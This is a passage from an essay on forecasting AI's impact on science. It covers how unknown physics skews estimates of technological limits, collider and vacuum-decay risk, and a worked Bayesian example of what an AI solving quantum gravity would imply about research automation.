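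Claims about technological maturity are uncertain for the same reason. A small chance of an important discovery can dominate such estimates. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that some unknown law raises the ceiling on technology a millionfold. The average ceiling is then about 10,000 times higher, although the most likely ceiling is unchanged. A decision based on the average would therefore depend almost entirely on a guess about unknown physics, though forecasters can ignore that guess if they only want to know what will probably happen this century.

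Unknown laws could also bring dangers. In some calculations with the Standard Model, the Higgs field is not in its lowest state. If it dropped to a lower one somewhere, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The calculations suggest this is overwhelmingly unlikely even over a period vastly longer than the present age of the universe, but unknown particles could make the field more or less stable.

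There is good evidence that colliders will not set off such a disaster. The most energetic cosmic rays have energies of about 10²⁰ eV, and when one hits a proton in the atmosphere, the energy available to make new particles is about 30 times greater than at the Large Hadron Collider. These collisions have been happening for billions of years without causing a disaster. This argument is less reassuring about machines that could create conditions that never occur in nature. A superintelligence might be able to build such a machine, so advanced AI could increase this risk as well as help people understand it.

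### What quantum gravity should do to a forecast

Suppose an AI system discovered a theory of quantum gravity and physicists accepted it. By Carroll's argument, the theory would do almost nothing for the economy, because its distinctive effects would appear far outside everyday life. But if the system had chosen the problem and found a new principle by itself, it would have shown the research taste that OpenAI's researchers find lacking in their agents, and it could presumably use that ability to improve AI.

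Failure would be much weaker evidence, because physicists may be unable to get the data they need, however capable their machines are. A forecaster could put rough numbers on this. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will automate nearly all research by 2035. She might give an AI a 20 percent chance of solving quantum gravity by then if she is right about automation, and a 5 percent chance if she is wrong. If an AI succeeds, her estimate should rise to

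0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 80 percent.

If none does, it should fall only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 46 percent.

The figures are guesses, but the asymmetry holds whenever success is unlikely either way. She would learn more from how often agents finish week-long projects without help, or from how many of the central ideas behind new models come from AI.

In the very long run, the content of the theory would matter more than who found it. A theory that explained dark energy might settle how many galaxies are within reach, and it could just as easily reduce what technology can ultimately achieve as expand it. If superhuman machines worked on quantum gravity for a century and got nowhere, that would be a reason to expect less from technologies that depend on it. By then the same machines could have transformed the economy using physics known before 1980.
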